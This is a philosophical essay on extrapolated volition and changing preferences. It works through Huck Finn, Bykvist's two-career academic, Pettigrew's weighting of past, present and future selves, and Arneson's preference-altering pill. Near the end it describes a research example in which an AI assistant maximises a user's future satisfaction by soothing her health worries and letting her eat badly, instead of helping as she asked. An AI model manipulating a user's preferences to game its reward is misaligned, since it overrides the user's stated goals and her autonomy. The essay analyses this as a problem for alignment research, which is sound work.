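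Huck looks a lot like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He wants his principles to move him, but his compassion moves him instead, and he puts this down to weakness. Fred feels hatred and Huck feels compassion, and each feeling conflicts with a principle he sincerely holds. A rule based only on which desires a person wants to count would therefore treat the two cases alike. An AI following that rule, if it asked Huck on the raft which of his desires should count, would leave out his compassion and help him give Jim up.

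Yudkowsky could reply that Huck would need to grow up a lot before anybody consulted his volition. If he knew more and thought for longer, he would surely see what is wrong with owning people, and then he would want his compassion to count. This is probably right about Huck. Bennett says Huck's basic trouble is that he cannot or will not think abstractly, and the extrapolation would give him more time to think.

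The result depends, though, on whether Huck still has his compassion while he thinks. On Bennett's account, people often improve a bad principle because they see what it leads to and can no longer bear it. He thinks something like this happened to the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and came out close to a pacifist. If the AI removes the compassion that Huck disowns before having him think for fifty years, it removes what is most likely to change his mind. If he thinks first, he will probably decide to keep it.

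In Yudkowsky's proposal, the question of which desires to include comes early in the process, but he doesn't specify whether the AI should put it to Huck as he is now or to Huck after he has had time to reflect. He suggests elsewhere that the AI could try a different order of evaluation if the first fails to produce agreement among people, but that would not help if everybody agreed on the wrong answer.

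Bennett's essay also includes a harder case, that of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. According to Bennett, Himmler had moral principles, though vile ones, and sympathies that conflicted with them. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this conflict, but he kept to his principles and praised his men for doing the same.

One of those men might let a prisoner escape out of pity, even though he believes that pity is never an appropriate reason to spare an enemy. He hopes to become harder, and this hope will deepen over the years until he looks back on his mercy with horror. His case is the same as Fred's with the feelings swapped. The officer has many false beliefs about his victims, and learning the truth might lead him to give up Nazism, but somebody would have to show that it would. Favouring warnings over recommendations would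 not help either, because "Don't let him go, you'll regret it" is also a warning.

Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against the kinder feeling. A mother whose sick child screams and clings to her should still hand the child to the doctor, and he thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War despite many ghastly incidents that might have made a person doubt it. But he also thinks he should keep his morality open to revision, since it could change in ways he would be glad of afterward. This is an appealing description of moral progress, but the officer who succeeds in becoming harder will also be glad of the change.

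### Which part of a person may correct the rest

Arbital acknowledges the difficulty in passing, noting that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. The Pomona College page similarly asks students whether their second-order desires are always what they really want, and why they should stop at the second order when someone could have a third-order opinion about those desires.

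According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt came to think in his later work that what matters is identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order attitudes rather than others. Huck doesn't do this, because after the slave-hunters leave he gives up on morality altogether and resolves to do whatever comes handiest. The officer might do it, which is a worry for this view.

Most readers will feel sure that Fred's better self is the one that disowns hatred and that Huck's is the one that lies to the slave-hunters. Experiments suggest that this confidence comes from a tendency to see the true self as morally good. In research described on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, people tended to say that a desire somebody rejects belongs to that person's true self if it is for something good, but not if it is for something bad. *Reply to decision letter #372*, from a replication of earlier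 work by Newman and colleagues, reports that about 800 participants gave an average true-self rating of 68.4 to changes for the morally better and 54.9 to changes for the worse. Individual answers varied widely, so this is only a tendency.

People also disagree about which desires are the good ones. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses a man called Pierpont who is attracted to men but disapproves of it because of what his church taught him. The public tends to think his attraction reveals who he really is. Most philosophers have held that people are defined by their deepest commitments, which would include Pierpont's disapproval. A procedure that simply sided with a person's principles would treat Pierpont's attraction like Fred's hatred.

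Someone who says that the better part of Fred should correct the worse is probably using their own morality to decide which part is better. Yudkowsky replies by imagining someone who proposes to bias the procedure so that it extrapolates compassion and leaves out hatred. This person used a human mind to judge that compassion is good and hatred bad, and the procedure already extrapolates such judgements as part of people's wish to be better. The judgement therefore doesn't need to be built in, and it could only come from human minds anyway.

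Yudkowsky says you also cannot begin by asking what you would want if you were wiser, because someone first has to define "wiser". The extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self". You can ask what you would mean by "wiser" if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the self who gave that answer, keeping track of how far you have come.

Starting from the current self also rules out some changes. Arbital holds that if a pill made you think it right to murder children, taking it would not make murder right, because "right" refers to where your present mind would lead, not to what an altered mind would prefer. Likewise, the extrapolation should be moved only by arguments you would endorse as valid, not by, say, a rotating pattern that hacks your brain. The AI may therefore reduce Fred's hatred but not his affection for people, because he would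 endorse losing only the hatred.

I find it helpful to separate two worries here, and the reply deals with only one.

Because the standards come from Fred, the reply addresses the worry that outsiders will impose their own morality on him. But the wrong part of a person might still take charge at the start and then approve of everything that follows, and this remains possible for Huck and for the officer. Yudkowsky thinks that most people yearn to be better and that this looks culturally universal, but he calls his own reasoning about it "worthless". If a wish to kill survived all the knowledge, thought and self-improvement, it would be part of the killer's volition, and only other people's wishes could count against it.

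### A friend who has heard the argument

Fred's friend cannot look into his mind or simulate the next fifty years of his life. Yudkowsky classes the conclusion that Fred really wants Steve alive as medium distance, which is further than he lets a human helper extrapolate. So if Fred hears the friend out and says he still disagrees, the friend cannot claim to know what Fred really wants. The friend can still refuse to help, warn Steve and call the police, but he would be doing so for Steve's sake.

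The reason for this restraint is that people predict poorly and like to meddle. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes that society makes exceptions, such as for parents with their children, and calls these exceptions dangerous.

Yudkowsky does not want an AI to defer to Fred the way a friend might after arguing with him. Suppose somebody gives Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous but grants it anyway once he orders it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between murdering someone with the genie and murdering them with a gun. When a friend gives up arguing, Fred still has only one man's power, but an obedient genie would grant whatever he wished at his worst moment, with nothing in the way.

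Better predictions and better motives would answer both reasons for restraint, but not the objection that Fred has a right to run his own life even when he is wrong about it. Yudkowsky can reply that the verdict comes from Fred's own mind, so no outsider is overruling him, but this will mean little to Fred if he doesn't recognise himself in the verdict. Fred may not even hear the argument. Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He adds that nobody would have to agree with it, so Fred could go on believing that Steve ought to die.

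### Fred and Huck under the four tests

By the disappointment test, the murder is a mistake if Fred's hatred fades, but perhaps not if it lasts, since he may be happier with Steve dead. The regret test gives the same results if only actual regret counts. If conditional regret also counts, the murder is a mistake even if the hatred never fades, because Fred would be horrified if it did. The result of the aim test depends on which aim is considered. Killing Steve would satisfy Fred's hatred and might protect other people, but it would be a poor way to start if Fred hopes to hate nobody. By the informed-choice test, learning more about Steve need not change Fred's choice. Only learning the truth about his own motives might stop him, and he might find a reason to go ahead anyway.

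Huck applies the first two tests to himself on the raft. He feels bad about having protected Jim, wonders whether he would feel better if he had given Jim up, and decides that he would feel the same. The disappointment test therefore can't decide between the two choices, and he would regret either one, which is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense. By the aim test, he failed if he was trying to do right as Missouri had taught him, and succeeded if he was trying to keep his friend safe. The informed-choice test helps little, because Huck already knows Jim better than anyone else on the river does. It hasn't occurred to him that nobody could have owned Jim in the first place.

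## Two careers, each preferred by the person who chooses it

Huck expected to feel just as bad whichever way he chose, but sometimes a person will be glad of either choice because the choice will change what they want. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist (2007) imagines an academic who can either teach philosophy in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever career she chooses, she will come to prefer it to the other.

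She knows all this before she chooses, so nobody can help her by supplying a missing fact, as Fred's friend could with the diamond. She also has no motive she is ashamed of. Her difficulty is a general one. Bricker observes in *Prudence* (1980) that people's values change throughout their lives, so what someone considers a good life at one time may conflict with what they consider a good life at another.

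In the reverse pattern, people regret whichever option they take, like the man with Yudkowsky's banana. Bykvist's example is a bachelor. If he marries, his ideals of marriage will become so demanding that his own marriage falls short, and he will wish he were single. If he stays single, his standards will stay lower and he will wish he were married. Bykvist (2018), in *Jagträd och välfärd*, calls this Kierkegaard's dilemma. Richard Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, adds the example of a novelist, Cheragh. If she writes her great novel, her literary standards will rise above the level of the book, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will know it would have met the standards she still has, and she will wish she had.

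By the regret test, both of the academic's careers are right and both of the bachelor's options are wrong, so neither person can use the test to decide. Conditional regret doesn't help them either, because neither is waiting to find anything out.

This is awkward for an adviser, human or machine, that works by predicting later approval. Suppose an AI predicts that the academic will be grateful if it nudges her towards Oxford. Ten years later she is, but she would also have been grateful if the AI had nudged her towards Sweden.

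### A life she would rank higher and like less

Even with regret set aside, Bykvist argues that her preferences can't settle which life is better for her, at least in the way people usually suppose. He gives each possible version of a person a score for each life she might lead. The score is positive if that version favours the life, zero if she is indifferent to it, and negative if she dislikes it. The numbers below are his, though he attaches them to two unnamed lives.

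| | Her attitude to the Oxford life | Her attitude to the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in Sweden | 8 | 6 |

We can think of Oxford as making her gloomy about everything and Sweden as making her cheerful about everything. She ranks the Oxford life higher in both places.

Bykvist then takes two principles that look hard to deny. According to World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for someone exactly when she would favour it while leading it. According to Dominance, if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, then that life is better for her. Applied to the table, they conflict:

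1. The Oxford life is not good for her, because she would feel nothing for it while leading it.
2. The Swedish life is good for her, because she would favour it while leading it.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so Oxford is not better than Sweden.
4. She would prefer Oxford in both places, so by Dominance Oxford is better than Sweden.

Bykvist gives up Dominance. He lets each possible self judge only the life she leads, then compares the strengths of those attitudes. Here that means comparing 0 with 6, so Sweden is better. He calls this thinking diagonally, because the cells he compares lie on the table's diagonal.

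A defender of Dominance could object that in Sweden she will always wish she had gone to Oxford, and that this regret must count. Bykvist agrees, but thinks her score of 6 already includes it. That score is her attitude to her whole life in Sweden, including any pain she feels about Oxford, so subtracting more for regret would count it twice.

He also describes a case without regret. Suppose that after choosing one life she would score both lives at −20, and after choosing the other she would score both at 20. Whichever she chose, she would be indifferent between them and would never wish she had chosen differently. Someone who looked only for regret would therefore call the choice a tie, even though she would detest the first life while living it and love the second.

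Dominance can even produce a circular ranking. Someone choosing between three lives, A, B and C, might rank them C, A, B from best to worst if she lived A, A, B, C if she lived B, and B, C, A if she lived C. She would then prefer A to B whether she lived A or B, B to C whether she lived B or C, and C to A whether she lived C or A. Dominance therefore implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, even though her ranking within each life is not circular.

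The diagonal method can also decide the bachelor's case. In one set of Bykvist's numbers that fits the story, the man would score his life at −2 if he married. If he stayed single, he would score his life at 6 and the marriage he never had at 8. By this method he should stay single, even though he will then wish he had married.

In 2007, Bykvist described a conflict between the idea that desires make a life good and the idea that preferences make one life better than another. His later paper, *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), instead describes a conflict between the first idea and a requirement that you prefer what is better for you. Without that requirement, someone can be leading the better life and still rank it lower. Her regret would then be sincere and stable, but it would not show that she chose badly.

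The method has to compare how strongly two versions of a person feel, although only one will ever exist. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also assumes that the attitudes are rational and autonomous, and that the two lives are equally worthwhile in themselves. These are large assumptions, and without them the best choice would be whichever one produced the most enthusiastic person, by whatever means.

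### Why being glad later can be a bad reason

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) begins with an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work, which looks like excellent reasoning.

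Concluding that you should do something because you will be glad you did it looks much worse in other cases. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby now. It would be harder than waiting and would probably damage her education, but she knows she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, so she concludes that she should conceive now. In another of Harman's cases, parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, which would let him hear. If they refuse, they will come to love the deaf adult he becomes and will be glad of their choice, and he very likely will be glad too.

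Harman argues that the young mother's gladness would be reasonable and based on an accurate view of her situation, so it cannot be dismissed like gladness that comes from a mind-warping drug or misleading evidence. But Harman points out that the girl would also be glad if she waited. The same reasoning therefore supports two incompatible choices, so it must fail for at least one of them, though this does not explain how it fails.

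Harman states a principle that might underlie the reasoning, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should have a preference now if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably have it, and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what matters. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs because they think you should treat a future self who knows at least as much as you do as an expert.

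One of Pettigrew's examples illustrates a relevant difference between preferences and beliefs. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits two weeks, she will avoid that risk but have a different child. If she has the first child, she will love it and prefer having it to having any other. That preference will be perfectly reasonable, but it will come from a bond with somebody who doesn't exist yet, so it gives her no evidence today about which conception would be better.

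The evening with the paper is different because Harman's values would not change overnight. Her gladness the next day would reflect something she already cared about and was in danger of neglecting. The academic's gladness in Oxford would be more like that of a man in another of Harman's examples. He likes challenging authority, but he expects the Army Reserves to teach him to respect it and knows he will then value the change. Harman argues that his future approval is not a good reason to enlist, though many people would find it convincing.

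### When nobody can imagine the other life

Bykvist stipulates that the academic knows how each life would suit her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing the biggest choices often can't know this. An experience is epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes your values and your sense of who you are. Having a first child may be both. Paul concludes that you can't make such a choice in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for you, because you don't know what the experience would be like or what you would value afterwards.

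Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine. She adds that even if they were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others say about their value. She then considers an objection that would apply to Deborah: parents are poor witnesses because they may treat their gladness that their children exist as evidence that having them was the better choice.

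In *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Dana Howard asks how much a prediction of regret should count in such cases. Sometimes the prediction points to an ordinary mistake. If 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it, the car probably has a fault that you would already care about, such as unreliability. The regret is then only evidence of the fault, which is the reason not to buy the car.

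Howard's hardest case concerns patients with recurrent lymphoma who undergo very intense chemotherapy and a stem cell transplant. Many say beforehand that they have no choice, because they see death as the only alternative. Afterwards, a significant number say they would not consent to it again. They had considered the pain, and had probably been through chemotherapy before, but they had not known what this pain would be like or that it would make them see palliative care as a real option.

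On Howard's account, their regret can be warranted even if they made no mistake. She compares it to selling a $5 lottery ticket for $20 when it has a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars. The ticket is worth $10 on average, so the sale is sensible, but you may still regret it bitterly if the ticket wins.

Howard rejects the simple rule of avoiding whatever you expect to regret, since you might expect to regret both buying a house and renting one. Comparing how often people regret each option is better, but a doctor or a judge could make the decision that way without consulting the patient. Howard recommends using a prediction of regret to make the patient aware that the treatment may change her priorities in ways she can't foresee, not to decide whether she should have it.

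Another of Howard's suggestions bears on Yudkowsky's idea of giving warnings more weight than recommendations. People are very good at adapting to their circumstances and defending their past choices, so if many of them still regret a choice, their testimony may be more reliable than that of people who say they are glad. She notes that psychologists have not studied this difference much. If the difference is real, it is a reason to trust later regret more than later approval, and one that doesn't depend on how many futures each rules out.

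### Giving past, present and future selves a share

Pettigrew's answer is to stop looking for the one self whose values should decide. He combines them all, giving each a share of the decision. When the outcomes are certain, a simplified version of his method gives option *a* the value

$$V(a) = w_{\text{past}}\,U_{\text{past}}(a) + w_{\text{now}}\,U_{\text{now}}(a) + w_{\text{later}}\,U_{\text{later}}(a)$$

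Each U measures how much one self values the option, and the weights w add up to 1. The later self is whoever the person will become if they take that option, so it may differ between options. When the outcomes are uncertain, Pettigrew averages over them in proportion to their probability, as in standard decision theory.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Alex Voorhoeve describes Paul, who has an artist's preferences. If Paul goes to art school, he will keep them and become a struggling artist. If he goes to business school, he will acquire a banker's preferences and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scores each outcome from 0, the worst that Paul can imagine, to 1, the best. Today Paul gives the struggling artist's life 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance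 of the worst. He gives the banker's life only 0.3, even taking into account that he would enjoy it, because he doesn't want to become someone who enjoys it. If he became a banker, he would give that same life 1.

To bring in a past self, suppose that as a boy Paul admired bankers, and would have given the banker's life 0.9 and the artist's 0.2. (Those two figures are invented for the illustration, and so are the weights.)

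| Weight on past, present and later self | Art school | Business school | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Art school |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Art school |
| 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.86 | Business school |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.70 | Business school |

If we leave the boy out and let *w* be the weight on Paul's present self, art school is worth 0.8 whatever *w* is, since he will be the same sort of person afterwards. Business school is worth 0.3*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 − 0.7*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 2/7, or about 29%. Above that, Paul should become an artist, and below it, a banker. Only the weight changes between the rows of the table; the careers and Paul's wants stay the same. With all the weight on the later self, the method is very close to Bykvist's.

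The units matter as much as the weights. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure equally well. If you halve every number on the banker's scale, it still represents the banker's wants correctly. But business school is then worth at most 0.5 when the boy has no say, and it loses at every weight. To get a definite answer, someone has to decide how much of the banker's satisfaction equals a given amount of the artist's. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem and presents the choice of weights as part of his book's central question.

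Voorhoeve doubts that only Paul's later self or only his present self should count. Counting only the later self ignores Paul's present interest in what sort of person he becomes, while counting only the present self judges the contented banker by values that may have become alien to him. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks would recognise. That would make Paul's two lives easier to compare, but it would mean giving up extrapolated volition's assumption that his own wants are the whole standard.

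Yudkowsky's procedure can help Paul because it respects people's wishes about which desires to keep, and Paul wants to keep the artist's. It helps the academic less if she doesn't mind which of the two people she becomes.

### Several extrapolated volitions for one person

Extrapolation has the same problem, because it also involves experiences that can change what a person prefers. Suppose the AI simulates the academic living both lives before it asks which she prefers. A simulated academic who fiddles first might then find Oxford stuffy. One who teaches first might have no patience for an intricate Swedish dance tune. Both would have tried both lives and would know the same facts, yet they would disagree about which life they prefer.

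Arguments can work the same way. Your mood when you first hear one may affect whether you trust it, and the arguments you already trust affect how you judge the next. The order in which you hear them won't matter if further thought removes these effects. But if it reinforces them, you have several extrapolated volitions, and something as trivial as the order of a reading list could decide which one the AI acts on.

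Bykvist thinks full information would sometimes bring the different selves to agree. A bachelor may want to be married only on condition that he would still want it once he was, and he will stop wanting it when he learns that he wouldn't. But people's ideals don't usually come with that condition. Someone who believes marriage is sacred values it whether or not he would go on favouring it, just as you may want to be honest in twenty years even if by then you would rather not be. Two fully informed selves with different ideals could therefore disagree forever. A theorist could define the ideal self as one who wants only what is truly worth wanting, but then, as Bykvist says, the ideal self's desires add nothing, because the theorist would have to know already what was worth wanting.

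Yudkowsky's notion of spread is meant to capture cases where the answer depends on the order of experiences, but an AI could easily miss this dependence. If it always presented the same experiences in the same order, it might get the same answer every time and report no spread. It would have to vary the order to detect the dependence.

### Whether anyone could compare all the lives

In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper objection to theories like Railton's. These theories need an adviser who knows what every life open to a person would be like. Sobel argues that a description isn't enough and the adviser would have to experience the lives. But if he lives them one after another, each affects how he experiences the next. To know what it is like to grow up in an Amish community and see little of the outside world, he would have to not know about that world.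 He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But somebody who suddenly remembers a thousand lives is in a very strange condition, and Sobel sees no reason to trust the comparison he would make, or to expect him to make the same one every time.

Rosati's version concerns character. What people notice and appreciate in a life depends on what they are like, so a single adviser would have to be able to see each life as the person living it would. An adviser who kept the academic's temperament would miss things the fiddler loves. One who could take up every point of view might no longer be recognisable as her, and she could reasonably ask why she should care what he thinks.

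Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson respond to Sobel's objections in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. They propose replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would extrapolate many versions of a person, from different starting points and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. No delegate would need to have lived every life, and disagreement among them would no longer make the method fail.

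This is a real improvement, since ignorance and odd memories are no longer obstacles. But it brings back Paul's problem with the weights, because somebody has to decide how many seats the bankers get. If the AI fills the parliament by sampling paths at random, it still has to decide which paths to sample from. If a person could go to one art school or any of fifty business schools, the bankers might outvote the artists just because he had more business schools to choose from.

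Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, is sceptical of extrapolated volition because he thinks there is no canonical way to scale a person up. To make a model of you more intelligent, someone has to choose what to enlarge, such as your memory, your patience or your readiness to doubt yourself. Each choice might lead to different wants, and nothing about you now determines which choice is right. This is a good point, but we may still be able to judge some extrapolations better than others. There is no canonical way to educate a child either, yet parents can tell some educations from brainwashing. Ngo's argument does give us reason to doubt that extrapolation would reveal a single answer that was there all along.

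### Keeping both lives open

Defenders of CEV can reply that it was always meant to keep people's options open, not to choose the academic's career. An AI that found high spread in her volition would therefore not push her towards Oxford or Sweden. It might make sure both offers were genuine, tell her what it could about each, and let her decide.

Leaving the choice open seems right for careers, and it also answers Paul's worry that people would no longer direct their own lives. It works less well when the options won't stay open. The lymphoma patient can't postpone her treatment for a decade of reflection. The designers also can't leave everything open in the procedure itself, because they have to extrapolate people in some order before the AI can find out where the spread is.

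Other defenders accept that extrapolation may have many endpoints but deny that this is a disaster. A person might have a thousand possible extrapolated volitions, most of which would lead to a future that she and most of her other extrapolated selves would think very good. Picking one at random would be arbitrary, but so is much of what makes people who they are, and the result would still be far better than a future that no version of her wanted.

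This reply works well for the academic. If the philosopher in Oxford thinks her own life wonderful and the fiddler's merely good, and the fiddler thinks the reverse, neither has much to complain about. Paul's case is harder, because the artist rates the banker's life at only 0.3. In the worst cases, each future self would be horrified by the path to the other, and which life counted as good would depend on which self you asked. Every future self's approval of its own life is weak evidence that the life is good, as is the academic's gratitude to the AI that steered her.

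A more defensible version would have the extrapolated selves judge one another's futures. The AI could discard any future that most of the other selves found appalling and treat the rest as acceptable. The selves would not have to agree on which future was best. The result would still depend on which selves the AI had sampled, and the AI might discard a strange but excellent future because none of the other selves could understand it.

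### Careers, marriage and the novel under the four tests

The disappointment test can give an answer for both careers and marriages because it compares how happy the person would be in each life. If the academic would be happy in Oxford but happier in Sweden, she should go to Sweden, even though she would never believe this if she chose Oxford. By the regret test, either choice is right for her, while either is wrong for the bachelor and for Cheragh. By the aim test, Cheragh should write her novel if she wants to meet her current standards, but not if she wants a book she will be proud of afterwards.

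The informed-choice test adds nothing in Bykvist's version of the career story, because the academic already has the facts, so her informed choice is whatever she actually chooses. If the facts must include what each life is like from the inside, as Paul would insist, the test can't be applied until she has lived both lives, and by then she may have the preferences of one of the two people who disagree about which career is better.

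## Pleasure: a pill that changes what the taker wants

In 2006, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill designed to make its taker easy to please. In his example, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would immediately remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Because these are easy to get, the pill would raise his satisfaction over his whole life.

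Suppose Arneson hears all this and refuses the pill, but somebody slips it into his coffee. He watches television happily for forty years and never wants his old life back, because the pill removed everything that could have made him want it.

Arneson was already happy, so the pill didn't relieve any unhappiness, and his new contentment doesn't rest on any false belief. Sam could take a pill too, so that neither of them grieves. Arneson would still have lost Sam, his friends and his work if the pill had left him wanting only to read about science all day, so television isn't the real trouble.

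Drugging him passes the regret test, but so would giving him a second pill that destroyed his attachments, made him miserable and stopped him from ever regretting anything. If the first pill is better than the second, it must be because of the forty happy years, and his lack of regret adds nothing to the case for it.

### The experience machine and the joy of discovery

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gives a better-known reason to doubt that satisfaction is enough. You float in a tank while electrodes give you the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and you believe it is really happening. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse the machine, because they want to do these things, not just experience doing them.

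Unlike the machine, which changes what you believe, the pill changes what you want. A man in the tank still wants to write a novel and wrongly thinks he has written one. Like Fred with his unopened box, he would be dismayed to learn the truth, so conditional regret counts against the machine. After taking the pill, Arneson already knows that he left Sam and doesn't mind, so there is nothing to tell him.

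Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) describes a conversation with the futurist Gregory Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. When Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them, Stock answered that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He accepts that the pills could work, unlike someone who refuses the machine because he doubts it would. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and enjoys it, so more enjoyment can't make up for the missing discovery.

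### The hedonist reply

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering make a life go better or worse, and they can explain why people refuse such a pill. Tomasik (2006) gives much of the explanation in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, although he ends up leaning towards idealised preferences. When people turned down Nozick's machine, his immediate reaction used to be that they had misjudged the trade-off, perhaps because they were discounting future pleasure, getting facts wrong or deferring to what others expected of them.

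They might also be letting one part of the brain overrule the parts that feel. Tomasik compares a decision to an election among many subsystems, and thinks the losing subsystems' preferences should still count for something. What a person says he wants is only one measure of what his brain favours, and he is often wrong about what he will like. Tomasik suggests that the brain's response to the actual experience should arguably count for more. A hedonist can say that Arneson fails to "fore-feel" his contentment, just as Sidgwick's drinker failed to fore-feel that the champagne would make him ill.

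A hedonist can also reverse the experience machine thought experiment. Suppose somebody tells you that you have been in the tank all your life and offers to unplug you into a real life you know nothing about. If you hesitate, perhaps you cared about keeping the life you know, whether or not it was real. Arneson's loyalty to his present life may be a bias of the same kind.

On this view, his refusal is much like Fred's request for box A. He objects because he can't picture the alternative, and he would stop objecting as soon as he had it, so his volition is to take the pill even while he refuses it.

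One definition makes this true by stipulation. If P(t) is a person's pleasure at time t and N(t) is their pain, their volition is whatever maximises

$$W = \int_{\text{birth}}^{\text{death}} \big(P(t) - N(t)\big)\,dt$$

Saving for old age fits this definition, and so does self-sacrifice if helping others feels good enough. But under this definition, a mother who wants her child to be safe wants the same thing as a mother who wants to feel sure that her child is safe. The definition also implies that Arneson's refusal is a mistake, whatever his reasons.

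The argument from bias is better, but it works only where there is a bias. Tomasik accepts that some people may be wired differently from him and rationally prefer something else. He also asks how an outsider could know that the outsider's second guess was more accurate than the person's own introspection. In one example, a man's neurons would on the whole accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but the man refuses. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should force him, and he calls the danger of overriding people in this way neural authoritarianism.

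### The case for existing attachments

People who overrule someone for his own good can usually point to something he cares about or will care about. A child who refuses the dentist will get a toothache and mind it, and a man who spends his pension at thirty will want it at seventy. Both are neglecting wants they will have anyway. Arneson neglects no such want by refusing the pill, because unless he takes it he will never become a man who wants only television.

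This supports the view that satisfying the preferences people already have is good, but creating new preferences and satisfying those is neutral. It resembles the view in population ethics that making existing people happier is good but creating new happy people is neutral. If we reject the view about preferences and say that enough new satisfaction can make up for Arneson's lost attachments, it is hard to see why enough new happy people couldn't make up for killing the existing ones. In 1982, John Rawls made a related objection to treating people as "bare persons", who would abandon any loyalty if a different one promised more satisfaction.

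Arneson's lack of consent explains only part of what is wrong. If he had swallowed the pill by accident, a friend who thought that only satisfaction mattered should be glad for him, while one who thought that nobody could compare the two sets of wants should, as Arneson noted, be neither glad nor sad. Many people would be sad, for Arneson's sake as well as Sam's.

Taken strictly, though, this view undervalues some changes that seem good. A teacher who gets a bored boy to love chemistry has surely benefited him, even though he had no earlier interest in it to satisfy. In a moderate version, new satisfactions would count, but they would outweigh existing attachments only if the gain were large. The boy gave up very little for chemistry, so the change in him easily qualifies. But somebody still has to decide how large the gain must be, and the change caused by a pleasant enough pill would qualify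 too.

### Asking people in a thousand years

A civilisation could alter itself as thoroughly as the pill alters Arneson. This is a problem for an AI that simply predicts what people will approve of in a thousand years and works towards it. Arbital objects that the AI's own actions would affect what people come to approve of, and that even if the AI did nothing, people might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. They might be entirely satisfied with the result.

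Extrapolated volition is supposed to avoid this, since it changes people only through facts, arguments and self-knowledge. When the AI consults the extrapolated Arneson, he should therefore still love Sam and be able to refuse.

A hedonist could answer that one of the relevant facts is what the contentment feels like. If Arneson can learn this only by feeling it, the AI has to give its simulated Arneson a simulated pill, and would then be consulting a man who no longer cares about Sam. The AI could restore his old desires afterwards and let him keep the memory, but if the memory came with a craving, his answer would be hard to trust.

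### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more ordinary example. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. Its developer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though when she first asked for help, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

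Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A reward function scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays fixed, which amounts to assuming that the user's wants never change.

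Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the user's cognitive state. It covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user would score a step, and each θ has its own reward function. The probability of what comes next is

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The user's new cognitive state depends on the AI's action, so the AI can change the user as well as the world. The problem is called normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state θ that the user might come to have.

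Carroll and colleagues argue that even if we treat the user's mind as part of the world and write one reward function that takes θ as an input, somebody still has to decide which θ should score each step. Using the current one is already a choice. They prove that once somebody has made this choice, an ordinary decision process with fixed rewards can always represent the problem, so the mathematics doesn't determine which choice to make.

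### Ten mornings with the pill

Suppose an AI decides every morning whether to put a pill in Arneson's coffee. The pill changes what he wants by the next morning, and the change wears off by the morning after that unless he has taken another. Each self has a view about the mornings when the other self is drinking the coffee, as well as about its own. The scores below come from Carroll and colleagues, who used them for other stories.

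| Score for one morning | No pill | Pill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undrugged Arneson | 10 | −100 |
| Drugged Arneson | −100 | 100 |

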